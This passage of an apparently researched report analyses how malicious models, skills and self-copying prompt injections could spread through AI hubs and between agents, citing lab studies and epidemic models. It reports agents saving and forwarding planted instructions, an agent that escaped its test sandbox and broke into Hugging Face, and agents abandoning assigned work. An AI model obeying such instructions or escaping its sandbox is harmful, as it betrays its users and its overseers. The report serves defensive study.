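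- Someone who trained the model further would run the instructions while loading the original. Training then changes the weights, and the program saves them in a new file. It would not normally copy the old file's loading instructions into the new one.
- People who download the new model would therefore usually escape the original payload, even if the new file is also in Pickle format.

Only four of the 24 derived models had moved to safetensors. Several of the others triggered warnings about their Pickle files, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness may have spread. The Pickle format had certainly spread to derived models, and it can carry malicious code, but someone would still have to insert that code.

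A project that names the model also may not load its Pickle file. The best-known project on the list is Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks, which names *distilbert-student* in its Hugging Face plugin. The cited file is written in TypeScript, whereas Pickle is a Python format, so the plugin probably sends text to a model on a remote server and never opens the Pickle file itself.

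### What a flag means

The most referenced of the 16,977 models is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. It accounts for 976 of the references, mostly in automated tests, and nobody would use it in a finished product.

To find more serious uses, Nguyen and colleagues narrowed their search to Python files that were not tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, or 16% of the original 5,040 repositories. They then looked for code that loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the weakness it was flagged for, and found 553 cases. In 272 of these, the developer had used a loading function with no safeguard against malicious files. In another 261, the developer had omitted or turned off an available safeguard. Some of these 261 may be safe, because some library versions may apply the safeguard by default when the developer omits it. None of the recurring code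 patterns that the researchers extracted checked who had published the model or whether its file had changed.

Those 553 cases are better evidence of exposure than the 21,313 references, but they still depend on the flags being right. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 Pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that every one was harmless. Most were versions of YOLO whose files use an ordinary Python function to rebuild the model, and attackers also use that function. Nguyen and colleagues' most reused flagged model is also a YOLO model. It accounts for 100 of the 419 derived models, so nearly a quarter of the apparent spread may stem from a false alarm.

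The number of malicious models among the 16,977 flagged is unknown. The sample of 21 doesn't show that all of them are harmless, because it came from popular repositories less than a year old, and malicious uploads are more likely to be obscure.

Very few models on the hub may be deliberately malicious. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a researcher checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. The scan may have missed others, and it could not count those that the hub had already removed. Still, five is so far below 16,977 that most flags probably mark files that could do harm but were not built to.

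All five malicious repositories used GGUF, a data-based format for running models on personal computers. The files carried a Windows program that gives an outsider control of the machine. A data-based format removes the instructions that run during loading, but the file can still contain something harmful.

### The hub's family tree

Derived models form family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed these trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face from the parents that publishers declare. One tree starts from a version of IBM's language model Granite and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the original's 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned (trained further) and 13 are quantised (stored with less precise weights to save memory). Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

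Wang and colleagues found 741,419 links between a model and the one it was derived from, so at most 29% of the models on the hub declare a parent. That is well above the 9% of skills that depend on another skill. The true share of derived models is probably higher, because publishers often omit or misstate these details. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) adds that such gaps make the supply chain look more fragmented than it is.

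*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that 161 base models had 98,436 descendants, which made up 90.1% of the 109,211 models in the study. The study collected models by following chains of fine-tuning, so it probably left out many that have no relatives. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that popular models tend to have more descendants.

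The great majority of model downloads are of original models or models derived directly from them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models derived two or more times, although its separate figures for second-round changes add up to 16%.

Unlike the links in npm's dependency graph, most links in these trees do not deliver updates, because a fine-tuned model contains its own copy of the weights. If an attacker replaced IBM's original Granite file, the 146 existing descendants would not change, and only people who downloaded the original afterwards would receive the malicious version. For fine-tuned and quantised models, the family tree therefore shows past copying but is a poor guide to where a new infection would spread.

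Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a program loads together with the original model, are an exception. Their users keep downloading the original and could receive a malicious update to it. The same applies to programs and hosted applications that fetch a model by name. Wang and colleagues found that 57,414 models (2.24%) had a recorded link to at least one hosted application. The most popular tenth of these, about 5,700 models, had 79.8% of the links. Since 2023, more than 90% of the links have joined a model to an application by a different author. An attacker who took over one of those 5,700 models could therefore reach many other people's applications, and guarding the same models would protect most of the applications with recorded links.

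### Whether a worm could spread through a hub

Loading a malicious model can infect a machine, but to spread through the hub, the malicious code would also need a hub token with permission to upload. People can download public models without a token, so many victims would have no such token to steal. The infection could still spread through people who upload models from the same machine or run automated training jobs that upload the results. Nobody seems to have measured how large this group is.

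A typical token would also give a worm access to only a few models. Wang and colleagues collected 1.22 million account profiles for 2.56 million models, or about two models per account. As on npm and the skill registries, a few large publishers would matter much more than the average account.

In September 2026, the malware in the MemTensor packages searched victims' machines for Hugging Face credentials. Two months later, the security company JFrog found credential-stealing models that an AI agent had published on the hub. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent was the malware's first known victim because it exposed its own keys while testing it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any other victim. The models came from an account the attacker controlled, so this was ordinary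 one-to-many distribution.

#### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the most serious known case, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the servers that process uploads. The dataset exploited two weaknesses, one of them in the feature that runs a dataset's own loading code. The intruder then took credentials for cloud services and internal systems, and moved through several groups of the company's servers over a weekend.

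An autonomous AI agent carried out the intrusion, and Hugging Face did not know at first which model powered it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) later identified it as an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity test.

An intruder inside the hub might not need users' tokens. If one of the stolen credentials had allowed changes to public repositories, the intruder could have altered many publishers' models at once. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It closed both routes the dataset had used, replaced the affected credentials, and advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

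The dataset ran code and led to stolen credentials, but it did not infect other datasets. No known model or dataset has used its victims' accounts to publish infected copies.

#### Names and versions

A program usually requests a model by its owner and model name and downloads the newest version at that address, so whoever controls the address controls what the program downloads next. An attacker could gain control with a stolen token or, if the hub allows it, by registering an abandoned account name. Programs that still use the old address would then download the attacker's files.

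Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face recommends requesting one exact version, identified by a code that changes whenever the files do. A program that does this will not load a malicious version uploaded later. However, the hub doesn't enforce this practice.

### Scanning and warnings

Hugging Face scans Pickle files with PickleScan and also shows scan results from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 8,859 of 9,544 Pickle files (93%) had a valid scan result. The researchers found nothing malicious in the other 685.

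Scan coverage may be worse for less popular models, since most of the 24 models derived from *distilbert-student* had no scan result. Scans of weight files also don't cover the other files in a repository. One of the models in JFrog's case had no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it.

Frequent false alarms make the warnings less useful. About a third of the scanned files carried the label "caution", although the sample probably contained very few malicious ones. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 697 harmless files, it flagged 177 (25%). These were mostly files that the hub had failed to scan, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. A developer who sees such warnings on ordinary models will probably learn to ignore them.

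Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what actions a Pickle file would take without letting it carry them out, then has a language model judge whether those actions are a normal part of rebuilding a model. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms across the 9,544 Pickle files. If attacks are as rare as the hand inspections suggest, most of its alerts would be wrong too, although a person could check 67 files in a few days.

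Even a correct warning may not reach the people who need it. It appears on the model's web page, but programs download models directly, and the developer who chose the model may not have visited the page for a year. npm users can run a command that checks their installed packages against a list of known problems. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, and no signal that appears when a program loads a flagged one. A warning is even less likely to reach users of a container image that already includes the model, because the image may never contact the hub again.

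Derived models have their own pages, which do not show their parents' warnings. These pages often lack licence labels too. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 908,449 related models and found that 4.49% of the parents of adapters lacked a licence label, compared with 56.67% of the adapters. For fine-tuned models, the share rose from 10.22% of parents to 25.92% of the derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description is, on average, about twice as long as its child's. If publishers often fail to copy a licence label, which has a standard field on the hub, they are unlikely to copy a security warning by hand.

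A model derived from one with malicious Pickle instructions usually doesn't contain the parent's payload, and the hub can scan each derived file afresh. The risk is greater when someone has tampered with the parent's weights to make it misbehave, because further training may leave the change in place and a scan for executable code would not find it. Such a model could pass harmful behaviour to its descendants, but it would not be a worm unless it also gained a way to publish.

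The software that loads models is more concentrated than the models themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built with many different libraries call the same few Hugging Face download functions, so a warning placed there would reach most of them. This concentration could also help an attacker. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, found that more than 1,300 other packages depend directly or indirectly on Transformers. A malicious release of that library could run on a user's machine even if every model there were in safetensors format. Since worms have already spread through npm and PyPI, people who use models are probably more likely to get a worm from a package than from a model.

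## Laboratory tests of instructions that copy themselves between agents

No skill, model or dataset is known to have spread itself from user to user through a registry, so researchers have written self-copying instructions and released them among agents on isolated machines. Their experiments address two questions that the public cases left open: how often an agent obeys a stranger's text, and whether it passes the text on well enough for the next agent to obey it too.

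### Three demonstrations from 2024

Morris II, a worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread between email assistants. The experiment depended on the assistants automatically indexing incoming mail. They searched this mail for background whenever they wrote a new message, so an old email could influence a later reply. According to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), each assistant that processed the malicious email leaked data and forwarded the instructions to the next. *AgentWorm* objects that the assistants were simplified and that the infection ended once searches stopped returning the malicious email.

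Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, tested how a malicious instruction spreads within a single multi-agent system, where several agents work on a job and pass their results to one another. The instruction, given to one agent, reappeared in its output and infected the next. The agents were already connected, so the experiment did not test spread between separate users.

In Agent Smith, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could read images. They put a tampered image in one agent's memory and let the agents chat in pairs. The infection grew exponentially and reached almost all of them. This setup differs from most real use, since few agents chat continually with unfamiliar agents.

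In earlier experiments of this kind, the agents' memory often stored incoming text and images unchanged. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in those cases the software, rather than the agent, did the copying. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose to adopt a stranger's instructions and repeat them.

### AgentWorm's trials

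*AgentWorm*, which first circulated in March 2026 as ClawWorm, tested whether instructions could copy themselves between unmodified OpenClaw agents. The agents ran on one isolated machine with separate files and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected one agent by hand, then gave it up to three attempts to infect another, each lasting up to eight conversation turns.

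A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the malicious text in AGENTS.md, carried out a harmful action after restarting, and included the text in its answer to a later, ordinary message. The researchers tested three routes (a web page, a skill and a direct message), three harmful actions and five models. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials, and 63% succeeded.

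| Model | First attempt, all routes | Up to three attempts, all routes | Web page | Skill | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 66% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 73% | 89% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 39% | 90% | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 42% | 87% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 37% | 53% | 31% |
| All five | 46% | 63% | 51% | 82% | 55% |

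GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most instructions sent in direct messages but followed those delivered in a skill about nine times in ten. Agents seem to treat an installed skill as already approved by their user.

The 82% figure for skills may overstate how easily a worm could spread through ClawHub. The researchers list "pre-installed skill packages" among the things they set up themselves, so the figure seems to measure what happens after a malicious skill is installed, not whether anyone would install it.

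The overall success rate understates the danger in one respect, because a trial counted as a failed attack if the agent saved the text and passed it on but refused to carry out the harmful action. Such an agent contributes as much to an outbreak as one that also carries out the action. Averaged over the five models, agents passed the text on in 73% of trials. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials but carried out the harmful action in only 48%.

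In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the malicious text was still in AGENTS.md every time.

### Chains of infection and the drift of retold text

A successful trial shows that an agent sent the malicious text to others, but not that any of them obeyed it. The researchers therefore also ran 90 chains, 30 for each route, in which every newly infected agent had to infect the next. They capped each chain at five hops. The mean length was 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages.

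Each hop succeeded 96% of the time through skills and 74% of the time through direct messages. Most of the skill chains were still going when the test ended. If those rates stayed constant, about two-thirds of skill chains would survive ten hops, compared with one in 20 direct-message chains. The conditions probably favoured the worm, because the chain tests seem to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the one that followed the instructions most often.

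The routes differ in how the text gets copied. A skill or web page is a stored file, so the fifth victim receives exactly the same text as the first. In a direct message, a language model has to write the text out again, and it tends to shorten and rephrase it. In the direct-message chains, orders gradually became suggestions and precise steps became vague, which made the next agent less likely to act on them.

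However, every victim on the skill route used the same skill, so the route depended on a single entry that ClawHub could delete, as *wake-up* did. Retold text doesn't depend on such an entry, but it loses its effect sooner.

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, followed this drift over longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages, and then each lost all memory of the conversation except what it had saved in its files. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original message had changed. An infected agent then met a new one, for up to ten hops.

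Some messages kept their meaning as they spread, while others changed a great deal and spread just as well. One that began by promoting American dominance became a note about the Linux computers the agents were running on. Another began as an appeal for AI rights but lost its position on rights.

This kind of drift would thwart an attacker who wanted to steal a particular password, but the text might still spread. A study that checks only whether the text is spreading may therefore overstate how much harm the text could do after many hops.

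Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that drift can be overcome. They tested three widely available agent frameworks and spread an infection over three hops between different frameworks. They also report producing text that still worked after agents had summarised it. They withheld many of their figures while the frameworks' developers worked on repairs, and gave compliance rates only as "high" or "lower", so their study does not show how often text survives drift.

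### EVOMAL and code that agents copy from a library

Code can drift less than prose, because a program that changes too much stops working. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write small programs for themselves and keep them in a library. The paper calls these programs skills, but they contain only code, unlike ClawHub skills, which are folders of instructions.

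Before writing a new skill, the agent reads the five existing ones that best match its task. If one of them is malicious, the agent may copy the harmful part into the new skill, then save and run it. An agent working on a later task can then retrieve that skill and copy from it.

The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. They gave six models 153 programming tasks based on real problems reported on GitHub. The agents could read the planted skills but not run them, so an infection could come only from copying. The researchers used only safe imitations of harmful code and ran them in a sandbox.

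The agents wrote a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. Nearly all of the copied code ran and contacted the researchers' test server. The total number of malicious skills rose from the eight planted to between 39 and 72.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the malicious parts removed, so there was nothing harmful left to copy. The measured rate fell to between 0.7% and 13.7%. The measure evidently also counts some harmless resemblance, but far too little to explain the main result.

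The planted skills included features that the researchers had added to encourage copying. When they removed those features but kept the harmful code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. Their secondary claim is that the weakness exists even without the features. But the same model scored 13.7% with no malicious code at all, so unless the researchers measured the two differently, 11.1% may be no more than the background rate.

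The choice of tasks also raised the rates. The 153 tasks called for tools like those in the library. Over the full set of 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. The highest rate in the paper, 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks), came from planting skills that suited one type of task. The harmless version scored 7 of 15.

#### Whether the infection sustained itself

In a longer test, the researchers deleted the eight planted skills after the first round and ran five more rounds. After each round, skills the agent had just written replaced half of the library. Any infection that lasted therefore had to come from copies the agent had written.

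Wu and colleagues also estimated a reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. An infection should grow if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. They multiplied three quantities: the chance that an agent copies a malicious skill once it has retrieved it, the number of tasks per round that retrieve that skill, and the share of new skills that the library keeps. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, this gives 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910, or about 7.3.

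| Model | Estimated reproduction number | Observed growth per round | Result after five more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | Rose to 68% of tasks |
| Gemma 4 | 4.44 | 1.04 | Rose slightly, to 29% |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 | Roughly steady |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | Halved |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | Almost gone |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | Almost gone |

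The observed figure is the average change in the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the two columns should not match exactly, but both should be above 1 when an infection is growing. The estimate predicted growth for all six models, but the infection grew in only two.

The clearest failure was with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied malicious code readily but never retrieved one of its own infected skills in 765 opportunities. The researchers had estimated retrieval by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library. In the real test, the library also contained everything else the agent had written, which could be retrieved instead.

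DeepSeek also tended to write narrow skills that later tasks seldom needed, while Qwen3 wrote general ones that agents kept finding again. This kind of infection spreads only if agents both copy a skill and find it later, and the estimate accounted for the copying much better than the finding.

The design of the test may have helped the infection last. The agents faced the same 153 tasks in every round, so a skill that matched one of them had another chance each time. Each round also replaced half of the library with the work of one agent, which no public registry does. In a version where the planted skills stayed in place, DeepSeek's infection did not grow when a quarter of the library was replaced each round, but it reached 60% of tasks when three-quarters was.

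The outbreak also took place inside a single library. Users who shared that library would each be exposed to what the others' agents had written, but if each user had a private library, the infection would stay with the first user affected unless that user's agent published its skills. Wu and colleagues did not test whether agents would publish them.

### Tests on newer models

*AgentWorm* tested five models that were popular with OpenClaw users in early 2026 or comparable to popular ones. Most were not the strongest available, and several later experiments suggest that stronger models resist better, though not completely.

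In one part of *Mind Viruses*, six agents worked together on a programming project after researchers had infected one of them. A message calling for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. However, Haiku agents took up a harmless message about protecting whales, and some dropped their work to plan a whale research project. The models that resisted the AI supremacy message may have been rejecting its harmful content more than the request to pass it on.

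The instructions spread much less when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all infections. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk "real but currently limited".

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a setting more like an office. Each simulated user had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another and worked only on tasks their users had set, such as reading a report or drafting a handover note. An infection could spread only if an assistant remembered the malicious text and put it into a later document, and another user's assistant then read that document.

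The researchers created 36 such groups of three to 12 assistants, put one infected document into each, and ran every group twice with each model. The infection reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% of those running Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Luna, the infection reached a second hop in 57% of runs and a fourth in 24%.

Three larger groups of 30 assistants started with three infected documents, and the infection reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running Luna. Across all four models, more than half of the infected assistants infected no others. A small number, whose documents many others read, did most of the spreading.

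These results depend on the assistants being able to reach an outside server run by the attacker, which helped keep the text intact. That server was a central point of failure, like the skill in *AgentWorm*, so an organisation that blocked unfamiliar servers would have disabled this version of the attack.

The researchers used an AI agent to search for effective instructions for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for Luna. They stopped the search for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about one run in five was reaching a second hop. They argue that stronger models make a successful attack more expensive but do not rule it out. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, which supports their view, but they did not establish whether a longer search would have produced a successful attack on Grok.

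Wang and Saxena collected published results from tests of single agents, which measured how often recent models follow instructions hidden in material they read. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a more adaptable attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. A worm would normally succeed less often because the agent also has to pass the instructions on.

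Self-copying instructions can also arise without anyone designing them by hand. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that some had emerged while it was training its own models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. None of these experiments included the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

### How well the results carry over to real users

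*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw with its default settings, which leave optional protections off, and found that one of these, a sandbox, would have stopped the worm. The defaults still seem a fair guide to the way many people run OpenClaw. None of the 50 users' configurations that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish their settings may be less careful than others.

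The absence of people is a more serious limitation. The researchers concede that in a real channel, somebody might notice one agent asking another to change its settings, and that ordinary conversation would compete for the agent's attention. They expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* partly addresses this by having users set every task, but it fixed those tasks in advance, so no user could become suspicious and stop. How often people would intervene is unknown, though this probably matters less for agents that work overnight or in automated jobs.

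The attackers in these tests also knew a lot about their targets. OpenClaw's code is public, so a real attacker could learn the same things. But the *AgentWorm* researchers had to adapt their attack for another framework, Hermes Agent, and success through skills fell from 91% to 57% with the same model, in 60 trials.

Each combination of model, route and harmful action had 50 trials. At that sample size, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between combinations mean little. Each model's overall rate is based on 450 trials and is accurate to within about five points.

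The trials reused a small set of fixed messages. They show quite precisely how five models respond to those messages, but much less about how the models would respond to different ones. A determined attacker might succeed more often than the trials did, and a careless one would probably succeed less often.

Successful attacks are also more likely to be published than failed ones, so some failures may have gone unreported. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites one partial failure. In a 2026 study of coding agents' skill files, the instructions never reached a second hop in an additional test with social media posts.

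For registries, the largest gap is in the second link, because no agent in these experiments found its user's publishing credential and used it to release an infected skill or package. The agents in *AgentWorm* needed only permission to send messages, and those in *EVOMAL* already had permission to write to the library. The npm worms have repeatedly used ordinary code to steal logins and publish with them, but no one has tested whether text alone could get an agent to do the same, and then do it again through the next victim.

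## Epidemic models of spread

How far a worm spreads depends on both its success rate and how many new targets each victim reaches. A worm that succeeds in only 5% of attempts can spread widely if each victim reaches a hundred others, while one that succeeds in 63% will die out if its victims rarely reach new targets. Epidemiologists combine these quantities into the reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to computer viruses since the early 1990s.

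### The threshold at 1

Suppose each infected agent infects two others before somebody cleans it. Ten infected agents then lead to 20 in the next generation, 40 in the one after that, and 10,240 in the tenth. If each infects only half an agent on average, the generations shrink from ten to five to two or three, and the outbreak ends after about 20 infections, including the original ten. The average number of agents that each infected agent infects is called the reproduction number. The epidemic threshold, which separates growing outbreaks from shrinking ones, is a reproduction number of 1.

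The basic reproduction number describes the start of an outbreak, when everyone can still catch the infection. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy et al., 2026), a paper on responding to ransomware, cites estimates of 12 to 18 for measles. The effective reproduction number describes later stages, when some potential victims are already infected and defenders have protected others. Flowerday and colleagues say a response should aim to push this number below 1, but they advise responders to use it only as a guide to direction because it is too uncertain for precise predictions. EVOMAL's estimates, for example, wrongly predicted growth for four of the six models.

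A reproduction number above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, even if the figure is correct. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, point out that an infection can die out by chance while it still has few victims. The reproduction number also does not measure speed. At a value of 2, an infection needs ten generations to multiply a thousandfold, whether a generation lasts three minutes or a week.

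### AgentWorm's forecast

*AgentWorm* includes a forecast for 40,000 agents, the number of active OpenClaw installations that the project reported in April 2026. In each "interaction cycle", every infected agent contacts five others and infects them at the rate measured in the laboratory. Users or automated tools also clean a fixed share of the infected agents, which can then be reinfected.

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, an agent that has been cleaned can be infected again. The model would fit agents whose users delete the malicious text from AGENTS.md but leave the agents' settings as they were. If cleaning made agents immune, the infection would always die out eventually, although it might reach many of them first.

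For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, the calculation works as follows:

1. At the start, each infected agent causes 5 × 0.40 = 2 new infections per cycle, so one infected agent becomes three. The equivalent continuous growth rate is ln(1 + 2) = 1.10.
2. If users clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the equivalent continuous cleaning rate is −ln(0.95) = 0.051.
3. As the infection spreads, more contacts are with agents that already have it, so growth slows in proportion to the share still healthy. The outbreak levels off when growth and cleaning balance, which happens when 0.051 ÷ 1.10, or about 5%, of agents are healthy. The other 95% are infected.

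If users clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the cleaning rate rises to 0.69 and the infected share falls to 37%. The next table applies the same formula to other cases, using the success rates of Minimax-M2.5 (84%), Kimi-K2.5 (40%) and all five models together (63%).

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleaned per cycle | Reproduction number | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
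| 5 | 84% | 5% | 32 | 97% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 21 | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 2.4 | 58% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 2.1 | 51% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0.7 | None |

The reproduction number here is the growth rate divided by the cleaning rate. In the paper's graphs, R0 instead means contacts multiplied by success, which is 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for Minimax regardless of the cleaning rate. These figures are the number of infections an agent causes in one cycle, but an agent may stay infected for many cycles.

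The researchers conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent widespread infection. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because the outbreak would end if users cleaned more than two-thirds of infected Kimi agents per cycle, or about 81% of Minimax agents. Whether users could do that depends on the length of a cycle, which the forecast doesn't give in hours. An attentive company might manage it in a week-long cycle, but hardly anyone could in a ten-minute one.

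The result in the last row of the table is uncertain because this case is so close to the threshold that the order of events within a cycle decides whether the outbreak grows or shrinks. Suppose 100 infected agents with one contact each infect 63 others. If users then clean half of all 163, as the paper's formula in effect assumes, about 82 remain and the outbreak shrinks. If they clean only half of the original 100, 113 remain and it grows.

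#### The forecast's assumptions

The forecast depends largely on its least certain number, the assumed five contacts per agent. The researchers call this number conservative, but they did not measure how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent talks to. If half of the infected agents are cleaned per cycle and the success rate is average, the long-run infected share is 51% with five contacts, 15% with two and zero with one.

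The forecast also assumes even mixing, meaning that every contact is equally likely to be with any of the 40,000 agents. Real agents probably contact the same few others repeatedly. An agent with the same five contacts in every cycle could infect at most those five, apart from reinfecting any that users had cleaned, whereas the formula gives 21 to 32 new infections when cleaning is slow.

The forecast also doesn't include any removals by registries. Deleting the single ClawHub entry behind the skill infections would have immediately stopped all new infections by that route. If users then kept cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle, the number infected would halve about every 14 cycles.

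The forecast is too low because it uses the rate at which agents completed every stage, not the higher rate at which they passed the text on. For Kimi, using the higher rate (55%) would raise the long-run infected share from 37% to 48% if users clean up half of infections each cycle.

### Measured transmission between assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, published in September 2026, recorded who infected whom instead of assuming a number of contacts. The figures come from its three groups of 30 assistants. Each group started with three infected documents and received about 190 tasks from users over up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran each group once with each of four models, for 12 runs in total, and traced each infection to the last document the victim had read from an infected source.

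| Model | Agents infected by step 15 | Average number each infected | Average for agents infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 |

Only the early reproduction numbers show whether an outbreak could grow, and these, from 1.3 to 2.1, are all above the threshold of 1. The later ones are below it mainly because few healthy assistants were left, and partly because agents infected late had less time to infect others. The average over a whole outbreak is always below 1, since each infection has one source and the researchers started the first ones.

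These numbers are far below AgentWorm's 21 to 32, even though nobody cleaned any assistants during the runs. Resistance explains little of the gap, because in the study's smaller groups, a healthy assistant that read an infected document caught the infection 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents healthy assistants read were infected. In the large groups, the infection spread at a fairly steady pace of about one more assistant every two time steps, whereas AgentWorm forecasts exponential growth.

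#### Unequal spreaders

Across the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others. Without it, Kimi's early reproduction number would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.1. Transmission was least concentrated for Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others.

Some documents stayed infectious for a long time. In one DeepSeek run, a single document infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those assistants and the ones they infected accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, an assistant read its infected document without becoming infected, but the document then infected three other readers. They and the assistants infected after them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. Cleaning or protecting one assistant does not stop a document from infecting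 others that read it, and the same would be true of a malicious skill left in a registry.

Unequal spreading also makes an infection more likely to die out early. A rough calculation using the study's average early reproduction number of 1.66 and its other figures suggests that an infection starting with one assistant would die out by chance about two times in three, compared with about one in three if every infected assistant had the same tendency to spread it. An attacker can compensate by starting in several places, as in the study, or with somebody whose work many people read.

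#### Limits of the measurements

Each early figure is based on 19 to 30 infected assistants, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers designed the groups so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. They placed 65% to 80% of the assistants within three hops of a starting point, and gave every assistant at least two documents through which the infection could arrive. A reproduction number above 1 is therefore partly due to the design.

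The attacker's outside server, which kept the malicious text intact, also raised the figures. When the researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the smaller groups without the server, one infected document infected 21% of assistants on average. The infection reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a third in 12%.

### Networks with hubs

Models that assume even mixing leave out hubs, which are members of a network with far more connections than average. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied the SIS model to networks in which most members have few links and a few have very many. They found that hubs make it much easier for an infection to persist.

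A hub with a hundred links has a hundred ways to catch an infection and a hundred ways to pass it on. Its effect on an outbreak therefore grows roughly with the square of its links. In this model, an infection persists if its spreading rate, the rate at which it crosses one link divided by the rate of cleaning, is above this threshold:

threshold = average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

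Two hypothetical networks of 100 agents show how uneven links lower the epidemic threshold, which is the average number of links per agent divided by the average of that number squared. In the first, every agent has four links, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. In the second, 90 agents have two links and ten have 22. The average is still four, but the average of the squares is 52, so the threshold falls to 4 ÷ 52 = 0.077. An infection can persist in the second network at less than a third of the spreading rate it would need in the first.

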